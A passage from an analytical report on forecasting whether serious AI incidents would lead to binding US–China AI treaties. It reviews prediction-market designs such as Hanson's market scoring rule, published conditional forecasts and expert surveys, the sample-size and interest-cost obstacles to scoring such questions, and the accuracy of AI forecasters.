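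Errors on real markets are often larger than a cent. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) compared moderately active markets on Kalshi, where traders can bet on combinations of events. The average spread, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, was 5.12 cents for 999 single-event markets and 11.89 cents for 549 combination markets. For combinations of just two events, such as an incident and a treaty, it was about 24 cents. A spread of 11.89 cents centred on a price of 8 cents would run from about 2 to 14 cents, and the conditional probability would range from about 5% to 35%.

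Some prices were impossible as probabilities. Rana and colleagues requested quotes for 33 combinations of a basketball result and a tennis result. Thirteen of the combinations cost more than one of their two events did alone, although two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is by itself. Dividing the combination's price by that event's price would give a conditional probability above 100%. This can happen because a trader on Kalshi requests a price for a particular combination, and professional dealers reply with quotes from their own models, which need not agree with the prices of the separate events. The quotes also include a markup, which would make a treaty look more likely after an incident than the dealers believe.

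### Combinatorial markets and Hanson's market scoring rule

An ordinary market needs at least two people willing to bet against each other. If one diplomat knows something about secret treaty talks, and everyone else is aware of their own ignorance, nobody will bet against the diplomat. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this the thin market problem and solves it with a computer program that always offers to trade. The program keeps a probability for every combination of events, and anyone may change any part of this distribution at any time.

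Hanson's method, the market scoring rule, turns a scoring rule like Metaculus's into a market. Someone who changes the probabilities receives the score of the new ones minus the score of the old ones. With the logarithmic version, the payment once the true combination is known is

payment = b × ln(new probability / old probability)

where b is a sum of money that sets the size of the stakes. Suppose b is $100 and a trader raises the chance of a treaty after an incident from 20% to 30%. "Incident and treaty" rises from 8% to 12%, and "incident and no treaty" falls from 32% to 28%. The trader gains $40.55 if there is an incident and a treaty, loses $13.35 if there is an incident but no treaty, and neither gains nor loses if there is no incident. The trader must deposit the $13.35 in advance. If 30% is the true probability, the expected profit is only about $1.13, partly because the bet counts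 in just 40% of cases.

The trade leaves the chance of an incident at 40%. This is useful because a trader who knows about treaties may know nothing about AI incidents, and should not unintentionally change the forecast for them. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proves that the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule with this property.

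Traders who prefer to buy shares can use the same system through a cost function. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, write it as

C(q) = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

Here n is the number of possible combinations, and q₁ to qₙ are the numbers of shares traders hold in each. A trade costs the value of C after the trade minus its value before, and the current price of a share in combination i is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum inside the logarithm.

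With four combinations, b = $100 and no shares sold, every share starts at 25 cents. Buying ten shares in "incident and treaty" costs 100 × ln((e^0.1 + 3)/4), or about $2.60, and raises the price to 26.9 cents. A larger b makes the price move less for each dollar spent, which lets people place bigger bets but also increases the amount the program can lose.

The sponsor who funds the program pays for those losses. If all combinations start at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln(n), which is $139 for four combinations. Because of this subsidy, people with information can expect to profit even if no other trader is willing to bet against them. According to Hanson's analysis, a sponsor who sets the starting prices to match their own beliefs expects to lose at most b times the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of those beliefs. For the example's four probabilities, that is about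 $99, but the sponsor could lose as much as $351 if the least likely combination, a treaty without an incident, occurred.

Covering all the combinations costs the sponsor no more than running separate markets for the incident and the treaty, which would together cost up to $102 on average. But prices become harder to compute as questions are added, because each new yes-or-no question doubles the number of combinations. Hanson considers exact calculation practical for about a dozen questions, or some 4,000 combinations, but not for 30, which have over a billion. Chen and colleagues proved that exact prices are very hard to compute in large markets even when traders can make only a few simple types of bet. This is a minor problem for AI treaties, since a dozen questions would cover several kinds of incident, a few capability thresholds and more than one definition of a treaty.

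Rana and colleagues propose a program that can handle more events because it tracks only the probability of each event and the relationship between each pair, which takes 465 numbers for 30 events. Every trade updates the prices of related events. In a simulation with Kalshi's basketball markets for one day in March 2026, the program would have earned less than Kalshi's dealers did, but with less risk for each dollar of profit. It learned from thousands of trades on games that finished within hours, whereas a treaty market might have few trades in a year. It also has no separate term for the joint effect of three events, as when an incident leads to a treaty mainly if relations between the United States and China are already good.

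*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes DAGGRE, a combinatorial market on foreign events that ran from September 2011 to May 2013 with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The market had about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month. It paid its users, but not according to their accuracy, so it did not test how well the rule's financial incentives work.

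### Asking a panel directly

The simplest method is to ask a group of people for P(I), P(T|I) and P(T|not I), and publish the medians. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed experts, who helped build "conditional trees", simplified diagrams of how the answer to one question changes the probabilities of others. Such forecasts are useful as soon as the panel gives them, and they don't need a site to settle the questions.

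Panels do not penalise experts for being wrong. An expert paid a fixed fee loses nothing by answering carelessly, and one who campaigns for a treaty may be tempted to exaggerate its chances. Organisers could pay members according to a proper scoring rule, but they would then have to wait for the result.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews experiments on "self-resolving" prediction markets, which reward forecasts without waiting for the real outcome. In one experiment, people estimated the share of black balls in a collection, and the self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one, though the review suggests that participants may not have understood the difference between the two. In a 2012 experiment, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market, but all the groups made large errors. These results are weak support for using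 the method on treaties. Without a real outcome to settle bets, traders can profit by guessing what other traders will say, and on a question with little evidence they could agree on a number simply because it is the obvious choice.

### What each method demands of participants

| Method | What participants must do | What they can lose | Result of a conditional bet or forecast if there is no incident |
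|---|---|---|---|
| Scored pair | Give a probability for each branch and keep both up to date | Points, rank or prize money | No score for the "if yes" branch |
| Called-off market | Decide whether the conditional price is too high or too low | Their stake | Refund of the stake and reversal of any profits |
| Joint contracts | Compare several prices and buy shares in the right proportions | The cost of their shares | "No incident" shares repay the stake |
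| Market scoring rule | Change any probability they disagree with and deposit enough to cover the largest loss | Up to the deposit | No gain or loss |
| Panel | Answer every question and explain the answers | Perhaps some reputation | The forecast stands, but nobody can check it |

A treaty specialist with no opinion about AI accidents has to take the most care with joint contracts. Buying only "incident and treaty" shares is also a bet that an accident will happen, so the specialist could be right about how governments would respond and still lose the whole stake if no accident happens. Buying "no incident" shares as well removes that risk, but the specialist has to know to buy them and how many to buy, unless the site's software does it automatically. A scored pair requires no trading skill, but the specialist also has to give a forecast for the case without an incident, which they may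 have thought about much less.

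## Conditional forecasts made so far

Conditional forecasts about AI incidents and capability thresholds have mostly covered domestic rules or the overall quality of the government response. Among the main examples, only one person's 2023 estimate covers limits that both the United States and China would accept.

### The AI Pathways workshop

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held the AI Pathways workshop in spring 2023, soon after the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 people took part over two days, in teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster. Questions received five or six answers on average, and Metaculus published the medians. With so few answers, one person's change of mind can move the median. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

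Participants estimated a 30% chance that by 2025 the United States would restrict the computing power allowed in training runs if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance if it did not. They usually reasoned that such a catastrophe could win support for policies that politicians considered too extreme at the time. Both estimates are about American domestic policy, not a treaty. Congress could cap American developers' computing power without China's consent, although some politicians might accept a cap only if China adopted one too.

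Metaculus resolved a question similar to the workshop's, on US restrictions before 2026, as no. A September 2025 copy of the Metaculus page shows that its users had put the chance at only 0.6%. The Metaculus question, which Manifold copied as *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, is about how much computing power a person or company may have, whereas the workshop's was about how much they may use to train a model. The federal government set neither limit, so the answer to both questions was no.

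This result is weak evidence about the accuracy of the 30% forecast. Nobody ruled on whether a moderate catastrophe had happened before the deadline, so it is unclear which of the two forecasts to score. Even if the 30% forecast is the one to score, it implied a 70% chance of this result.

The forecasts also fit poorly with another from the same workshop, which put the chance of American compute restrictions by 2027 at 15%. The chance by 2025 cannot be higher than that. The conditional forecasts were 30% with a catastrophe and 10% without one, so the overall chance by 2025 is at most 15% only if the chance of a catastrophe before then was at most 25%. But participants put the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 at 80%. If the risk was the same every year, the chance of a catastrophe was about 31% by the start of 2025 and 46% by the end, which makes the overall chance of restrictions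 16% to 19%. The mismatch is small and probably arose because different people answered different questions.

Participants gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty on transparency over large training runs by 2030. That forecast was unconditional, but given the 80% chance of a moderate catastrophe, the chance of a treaty after a catastrophe could be at most 16/80, or 20%, even if every future with a treaty also contained a catastrophe. If a catastrophe tripled the chance of a treaty, as participants thought it would triple the chance of compute restrictions, the chance of a treaty would be about 18% with a catastrophe and 6% without one.

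The workshop participants repeatedly stressed the importance of warning shots, but they implied at most a one-in-five chance of a treaty that would only require transparency. However, this upper limit applies to the workshop's very mild trigger. A disaster that killed thousands would be a small part of that 80%, so participants could have thought a treaty much more likely after one.

One of the workshop's scenarios describes an incident that leads to binding limits. In 2026, terrorists use a language model to hack email accounts and security cameras and blackmail politicians in several countries with real and faked material. Many politicians resign, and the scandal leads to suicides and an assassination. When investigators discover the cause, governments begin to coordinate a pause. China at first resists an American-led treaty, then joins because its access to AI chips depends on doing so.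 The outcome also depends on China being at least five years behind and on only four organisations or partnerships being able to train the most advanced models. Metaculus published no probability for the scenario.

Policy can also change without a disaster. In another workshop forecast, participants put the chance of a requirement to report large training runs by 2026 at 15%. Within months, President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced one, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

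### An agreement after a "risk awareness moment"

*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) comes closest to a conditional forecast of binding limits. It considers an agreement, called CHARTS, that would regulate the training of AI systems and include at least the United States and China. The condition is a "risk awareness moment", after which concern about extreme risks from AI is so high that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". An accident, an influential publication or an impressive new model could cause such a moment.

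Guest estimates a roughly 40% chance that the United States and China would seriously negotiate the agreement if policy elites and the public in both countries had had a risk awareness moment and campaigners pushed hard for it. Guest multiplied two estimates to get this figure. The first is a chance of about 60% that the American side would want such a deal despite the costs and its distrust of China, and the second is a 70% chance that the two sides would then overcome obstacles such as disagreement about inspections. Guest found no good base rate for how often proposed agreements succeed, so both estimates rest on judgement alone.

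"Seriously negotiate" here means talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first. Guest expects a signed agreement about four years after the risk awareness moment, with a 90% chance that it would take between two and eight. This estimate does have historical data behind it. Guest averaged the negotiating times of five groups of agreements, giving more weight to the most relevant:

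| Group of agreements | Weight | Average negotiating time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

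The weighted average is 4.5 years, which Guest shortened mainly because frightened governments would hurry. Without the safeguards agreements, the average would be 3.3 years.

These times greatly affect forecasts with a short window. If the time to signature follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve stretched towards longer times) with a median of four years and Guest's range, about a quarter of successful negotiations would finish within three years and 70% within five. Multiplying by 40% gives a 10% chance of a signed agreement within three years of the risk awareness moment and a 28% chance within five.

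Guest thinks an agreement of this kind is out of reach until policy elites in at least one of the two countries have had a risk awareness moment, which implies a forecast close to zero without one. The chance after an incident would be lower than the 10%, because many incidents would not cause such a moment. If half of them did, and no agreement was possible otherwise, the chance would be 5%.

*How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, a follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, tried to forecast the trigger itself. It gave a 44% chance that a risk awareness moment was already happening among American policy elites, and 57% for their Chinese counterparts. If not, it gave a 60% chance of one by 2026. Overall, it gave at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time for the agreement to be useful. A forecasting site could hardly settle a question that depends on this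 trigger if a specialist cannot tell whether it is already happening.

### A capability threshold

In 2025, 52 forecasters on a Metaculus conditional pair put the chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050 at 30% if machines matched human intelligence by 2040, and at 15% if they did not. Like the workshop's forecasts, these are about domestic policy.

The 15-point gap may understate how strongly forecasters expect the government to react. Restrictions could come first, say in 2032, and slow development so much that machines do not match humans by 2040. That outcome would count as restrictions without the capability, and would raise the 15%.

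The levels of the two conditional forecasts are harder to trust. In 2026, Metaculus's unconditional forecast for the same outcome was 39.9%, from 106 forecasters. The three numbers are inconsistent because the unconditional forecast is higher than both conditional ones. The most likely explanation is that more people forecast the unconditional question and kept it up to date, while the conditional forecasts became outdated. Anyone relying only on the conditional forecasts in 2026 would have thought Metaculus users considered restrictions much less likely than they actually did.

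### An insufficient response to a million deaths

In August 2024, Metaculus opened a question about the policy response to an AI disaster that kills more than a million people. An early copy of the page shows a 69% chance that the response would be insufficient, based on 22 forecasters. The forecast was later 75% with 23 forecasters, and in 2025 it was 78% with 34. The rise from 69% to 75% with only one more forecaster suggests that a few people can easily move the forecast.

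The question comes from the study by McCaslin and colleagues. They count the world's response to a disaster as "insufficient" if, within two years, a panel of experts judges that the response so far has reduced the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%.

How easily governments could meet that standard depends on whether the 10% is relative or in percentage points, which the definition does not specify. If a response cut the chance of another disaster within three years from 20% to 15%, it would be sufficient in relative terms, because the chance fell by a quarter, but insufficient in percentage points, because it fell by only 5. If the chance started below 10%, every response would be insufficient in percentage points.

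On either reading, the 78% is better taken as a sign of general pessimism about governments, not as the chance that states fail to agree a treaty. Governments could make another disaster much less likely without a treaty, by shutting down the systems responsible. A treaty could also come too late. Guest estimates only about a 5% chance that an agreement would take less than two years, so the panel would usually give its verdict while diplomats were still negotiating. There is also no matching forecast for a world without the disaster, so the 78% gives no conditional gap.

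### Expert surveys in 2026

Foreign policy experts were more optimistic about the direction of change. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran from April 30 to June 16, 2026. It received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. More than 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent by 2035, and 9% expected it to have minimal effect, so at most about a fifth expected it to fragment governance.

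These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities of an agreement. The survey measured coherence on a scale where 100 meant that all major countries follow common, enforced rules, and the median forecast for 2035 was 29. A respondent who thought an accident would raise the score from 20 to 25 would count among the 70%, as would one who expected it to produce a treaty. The kind of crisis also matters, since 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment governance. An AI accident could have the same effect if one country blamed the other for it.

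For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between May 19 and June 10. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The published highlights do not include the chance of a restriction if a harmful event happens first.

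Experts gave a one-in-four chance that a harmful event, if one occurs by 2050, would happen by 2031. Combined with their forecast for 2050, this implies about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Even if the event always led to a restriction, it would account for only 16 of the 50 percentage points in the forecast of a restriction. The other 34 must come from the 84% of futures without a harmful event, so the chance of a restriction in those futures is at least about 40%. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that experts do not think governments need a disaster before they restrict a model.

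Forecasters who expected early restrictions saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI was already dangerously capable. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not settle the survey question because Anthropic had already released both models.

Some of the panel's questions used a capability threshold as a condition, comparing slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. But the outcomes in the published highlights were harms, such as catastrophes, cybercrime and the spread of authoritarian government. Some forecasters wrote that warning events would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of the world's population, but they gave no probability for those rules.

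### Forecasts that start from the policy

Several other conditional forecasts estimate what would happen if a policy were in place. Participants at the AI Pathways workshop, for example, considered restrictions on the interfaces through which programs use language models. They put the chance that AI agents would repeatedly improve their own software at 90% without such restrictions and 67% with them.

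Metaculus had a similar pair of questions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, depending on whether three leading AI companies agreed before 2026 to constrain their systems' capabilities. The 15 forecasters expected AGI in May 2030 with such a commitment and in April 2028 without it. The companies made no such commitment, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed one.

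The question about a million deaths has also been used as a condition. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* is a market on whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive at some point this century. Its price was 66% if the response to the disaster was insufficient and 4% otherwise, but only two people had traded. A Metaculus series based on the study by McCaslin and colleagues also has four conditional pairs, all with human extinction as the outcome. Such forecasts show how much people think a policy would help, which matters to campaigners, but not how likely governments are to adopt it.

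### The forecasts side by side

The table leaves out the forecasts that start from a policy. It includes the Metaculus pair about TikTok because its outcome is a treaty.

| Source | Trigger | Outcome | If the trigger occurs | If it does not | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Pathways workshop, Metaculus, 2023 | Moderate AI catastrophe | US compute restrictions by 2025 | 30% | 10% | 5 or 6 on average |
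| Guest, 2023 | Risk awareness moment in both countries, plus a strong campaign | Serious US–China negotiations on training limits | 40% | Close to 0 (implied) | 1 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | US compute restrictions before 2050 | 30% | 15% | 52 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | AI kills over a million people before 2050 | Insufficient policy response | 78% | Not applicable | 34 |
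| Brandt and Segal, 2026 | Serious AI accident | More coherent AI governance by 2035 | Over 70% of respondents expect it | Not asked | Up to 362 |
| Metaculus, Conditional Cup | TikTok ban or forced sale | US–China AI treaty | 1% | 5% | 11 |

None of these forecasts addresses whether a binding international agreement would follow an AI incident. Forecasters who gave probabilities both with and without an AI-related trigger thought the trigger would make government action 15 to 40 percentage points more likely. Even with the trigger, they put the chance of action at 40% or less.

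The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters probably shared many assumptions. Metaculus organised the workshop and hosts the capability pair, and Guest wrote for the same community of people worried about extreme AI risks. All the forecasts except the capability pair also come from very small groups, and by 2026 the pair did not fit Metaculus's own overall forecast.

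These sources give only indirect estimates of the chance of a treaty soon after an incident. The workshop's numbers imply at most a 20% chance of a transparency treaty by 2030 in futures with a mild catastrophe, and Guest's imply about a 10% chance of a signed agreement on training limits within three years of widespread alarm. A forecaster starting from these figures would put the chance of a binding treaty within three years of a typical serious incident at perhaps 5% to 10%, and higher after a disaster bad enough to frighten both governments at once.

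## Why so few of these questions yield usable data

Nobody can yet check whether the chance of a treaty after a serious AI incident is nearer 5% or 10%. The incident has to happen first, and even then a single case would provide little evidence about the true rate.

### Rare triggers and small samples

If 100 conditional questions each have a trigger with a 5% chance of occurring, the site will annul about 95 of them because their triggers don't occur. Only the remaining five or so can be used to measure how accurate the forecasts were.

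Suppose forecasters say that states sign a treaty after 20% of incidents, and a critic says 10%. A statistician can assume that the critic is right and see whether there are enough treaties to reject that assumption. A common standard allows a 5% risk of rejecting the critic's rate if it is correct, and demands an 80% chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 20%. The usual approximation for the number of triggered questions is

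n = [(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.20 × 0.80)) / (0.20 − 0.10)]² ≈ 69

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. An exact calculation gives a slightly higher answer of 78 questions. With 70, the statistician would reject the critic's rate after 12 or more treaties. That would happen about 4% of the time if the true rate was 10%, and 77% of the time if it was 20%, just short of the 80% target. If a fifth of the triggers occur, forecasters would have to answer 350 to 390 questions to get 70 to 78 that count.

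Smaller probabilities need far larger samples, as the same approximation shows.

| Rates to tell apart | Triggered questions needed | Total if 1 in 5 triggers occurs | Total if 1 in 20 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 70 | 350 | 1,400 |
| 5% and 10% | 150 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 1% and 2% | 790 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

These figures also depend on the questions being independent, meaning that the answer to one is no guide to the answer to another. AI treaty questions are far from independent, because one accident could trigger dozens of them on the same day and the same few governments would decide the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with questions about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depended on who won the 2024 presidential election, so a forecaster who guessed the winner could look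 skilled on all of those.

If every pair of questions has the same correlation r, then n questions contain only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a weak correlation of 0.1, 70 questions are worth about nine. Writing more questions hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 in this case. No number of questions would then be enough to tell 20% from 10%.

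Analysts who collect settled questions before the deadline also get a biased sample, because only a yes can settle these questions early. Every question with a 2032 deadline that had settled by 2030, for example, would have ended in a treaty. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one test of AI forecasters had settled early in this way, which gave away the answers.

### Money tied up for years

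Traders also give up bank interest while they wait for a market to settle. Suppose a called-off market prices a treaty after an incident at 20 cents. A trader who believes the chance is only 10% can buy a "no" share for 80 cents. If the incident happens, the share is worth 90 cents on average, so the expected profit is 10 cents, or 12.5% of the stake. But the incident has only a 40% chance of happening, and otherwise the trader gets the 80 cents back, so the expected return is 5%. If the market takes five years to settle, a bank deposit at 4% a year would earn about 22% over that time, with almost no risk.

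Even a larger mistake in the price might not attract the trader. Someone certain that no treaty would follow could expect a return of only 10% at this price, and the price of a treaty would have to reach about 35 cents before that return matched the deposit. Traders who only want to make money would therefore leave a price of 30 cents alone, even if they were sure it should be zero.

Traders who think the price is too low have a better deal, because "yes" shares are cheap. If they put the chance of a treaty at 30%, they pay 20 cents for an expected profit of 10 cents. Their return is 50% if the incident happens and 20% overall, nearly as much as the deposit would earn. This is another reason, besides the losses on cheap Kalshi contracts, to suspect that low prices are too high. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes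 a 2012 model by the economist Antweiler in which this imbalance pushes the prices of long-term contracts towards 50 cents. A study of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a prediction market, found that pattern in real trades.

The effect is visible even when nobody doubts the outcome. For months, traders on Polymarket could buy "no" shares for about 96 cents in a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. According to *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026), such a price is compatible with near certainty that he would not, because a buyer would earn only about 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year. Read simply as a probability, the price would imply a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Gebele and Matthes instead model a price as the probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. Near-certain contracts tended to look less certain the longer they had to run, and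 this tendency shrank by roughly 48% to 88% after they corrected prices for the discount.

Exchanges can offset the cost by paying interest on open bets. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, although Polymarket pays its 4% a year only on selected long-dated markets. With interest, the trader in the example would expect to earn slightly more than the deposit pays, but could still lose the whole stake. The exchanges calculate interest on the current value of a bet, so the payments shrink if the price moves against the trader.

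By February 2026, no market lasting more than about a year and a half had opened and settled since interest payments began, so Maresca tested their effect with simulated traders run by language models. When the wait grew from four days to two years, prices moved only 0.72 percentage points further from the true probability, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in the Intrade study. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62%. Real traders may be less rational than the simulated ones, and none of the simulated bets had a condition that could lead to a refund. Interest would probably make treaty prices more accurate, but it would not prevent bets from being annulled when their condition isn't met.

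### Little reward for the effort

Interest also doesn't pay traders for their time. The model question in this report is about 200 words long, and a trader has to study every clause and guess how a council of five would apply it. At an expected return of 5%, a trader who does that work and bets $100 earns $5 on average and waits five years to receive it.

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that conditional markets have spread slowly partly because refunds are difficult and partly because customers prefer to bet on sport. Complexity alone can't be the reason, because customers already trade heavily in parlays, which are bets that combine several events. According to Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, about $68 billion of the roughly $142 billion that customers traded on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026 involved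 parlays.

Traders do bet on AI when the answer will come soon. On October 10, 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Traders who bet for those three weeks gave up only about 0.2% in interest from a 4% deposit, so even a small error in the price was worth correcting. The report didn't give the amount traded, so readers could not tell whether the 40% reflected many large bets or a few small ones. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had attracted $319,365 of trading by early November. By contrast, only two people had traded in Manifold's market conditional on the response to an AI disaster. The company markets can't substitute for markets on treaties, because a voluntary pause by one developer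 is not a limit that states have accepted.

Forecasters who compete for accuracy rather than money also gain little from forecasting unlikely events. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where yes counts as 1, no counts as 0 and lower scores are better. If an event has a 50% chance, a forecaster who says so scores 0.25, and one with perfect foresight scores 0. For an event with a 5% chance, an honest forecast averages 0.0475, so perfect foresight can improve the score by only that much. Annulment reduces this gain further, as it does with Metaculus's log scores. A forecaster who wants to climb a ranking therefore has more reason to spend time on close elections.

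Mistakes in settling questions matter more when the event is unlikely. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and that an automated system for settling questions had an error rate of 1% to 5%. If a judge gets 2% of cases wrong, an event with a true chance of 1% will settle as yes about 3% of the time. A correct market price would then be about 3%, and most of it would reflect the judge's mistakes.

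Finally, traders have to be able to collect their winnings. A reader of *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a post by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, asked in a comment why anyone would bet real money on a catastrophe that would destroy the market and money itself. This objection doesn't apply to an accident that kills 100 people, since exchanges would open as usual, but it gets stronger as the disaster gets larger. Suppose a severe incident is equally likely to leave the financial system working or to wreck it, and the chance of a treaty is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second. The overall chance is 30%, but traders who expect money to be worthless after a collapse would consider only the first case and pay about 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a treaty is signed.

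### Paying people to trade

In the same post, Sempere suggests an ambitious project of 100 Polymarket questions about the future of AI, each with $1 million of liquidity, meaning money available to take the other side of people's bets. Traders could then place large bets without moving the price much, and research into a question would be worth more.

A $1 million subsidy would not make up for the interest traders lose while they wait for the question to resolve. Suppose a sponsor will lose up to $1 million on a yes-or-no market that runs on Hanson's market scoring rule and opens at 50%. Other traders have since moved the price to 20%, and a trader who believes 10% is correct has to put up $1 million to move it there. The trader's expected profit is about $53,000 if the incident happens, or $21,000 after counting the 60% chance that it doesn't and the stake is refunded. The same $1 million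 would earn about $217,000 over five years in a 4% deposit. If the exchange also paid 4% on the stake, the $21,000 would be a reasonable reward for studying the question, so the subsidy and the interest work much better together.

Long-dated markets can attract money if people care about the subject. Sempere mentions one on whether JD Vance will win the 2028 presidential election, which pays 4% interest and had about $5 million of trading. But Sempere doubts that the Polymarket project would be the most efficient use of $100 million, and would rather fund selected forecasting organisations. Sempere also points out that forecasters work hardest on questions they know will affect important decisions. A foreign ministry could therefore improve the forecasts cheaply by announcing in advance how it would use them.

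Money can't create more incidents, however. Even with perfect prices on all 100 questions, the number of triggered cases would stay the same.

### Nearer outcomes and milder triggers

Question writers can ask about a step before signing, such as whether the United States and China open formal negotiations on binding limits within a year of an incident. Guest expected a treaty to take about four years from the alarm, so such a question could be resolved several years sooner. More likely outcomes also need smaller samples. Telling a rate of 40% from one of 20% takes about 29 triggered questions, while telling 20% from 10% takes about 69.

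The weakness is that talks often fail. If states can't sign a treaty without negotiating first, then

P(T|I) = P(negotiations|I) × P(T|negotiations and I)

If negotiations have a 40% chance of starting and, once started, a 25% chance of producing a treaty, the chance of a treaty is 10%. The early question, whether negotiations start, tests only the 40% estimate. Governments can also open talks to calm the public without intending to accept any limits, and a serious incident gives them a strong reason to do so.

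Question writers could also vary the trigger, with separate questions about what follows an AI incident with at least 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths. Each question would have the same set of possible outcomes, from a joint statement to a treaty in force. The mildest incidents would happen most often and on separate occasions, so their results would be closer to independent than those of many questions about one disaster. Forecasters who expected too much from governments after small incidents would find out early.

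But results from mild incidents might not apply to severe ones. People who believe in warning shots expect governments to ignore small accidents and react strongly once the harm passes some threshold. Twenty small accidents without a treaty would fit both their view and the view that incidents never matter.

### Machine forecasters

AI systems remove several of these obstacles. They don't need a return on their capital, and they can read long criteria and answer thousands of questions at little cost. Some companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a service that forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent, which would help prevent mismatches like those between Metaculus's separate forecasts.

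Under Abaluck's proposal, a government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI developer. Each model would estimate the chance of events such as a biological disaster within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned. If the estimates rose above a set threshold, regulators would normally pause development of the most advanced models and carry out an audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves the general threshold open, but says a chance of human extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action.

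Disasters are too rare to show whether such forecasts are accurate, so Abaluck would test the models on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. Treaty forecasters could do the same with summits, joint statements and new export controls. This method assumes that a model that predicts frequent events well also predicts rare ones well. Abaluck's tripwire would make that assumption harder to check, because a high forecast would trigger a pause, which would prevent the event the forecast depended on. Regulators would mostly see results for the low forecasts.

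On ordinary questions, AI forecasters have caught up with very good human forecasters. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, a gap that could be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark, although the human forecasts it used dated from 2024.

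Most of those questions were ordinary ones that settled within months. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the idea. The specialists Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, but they would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute expected better measurements within a few months.

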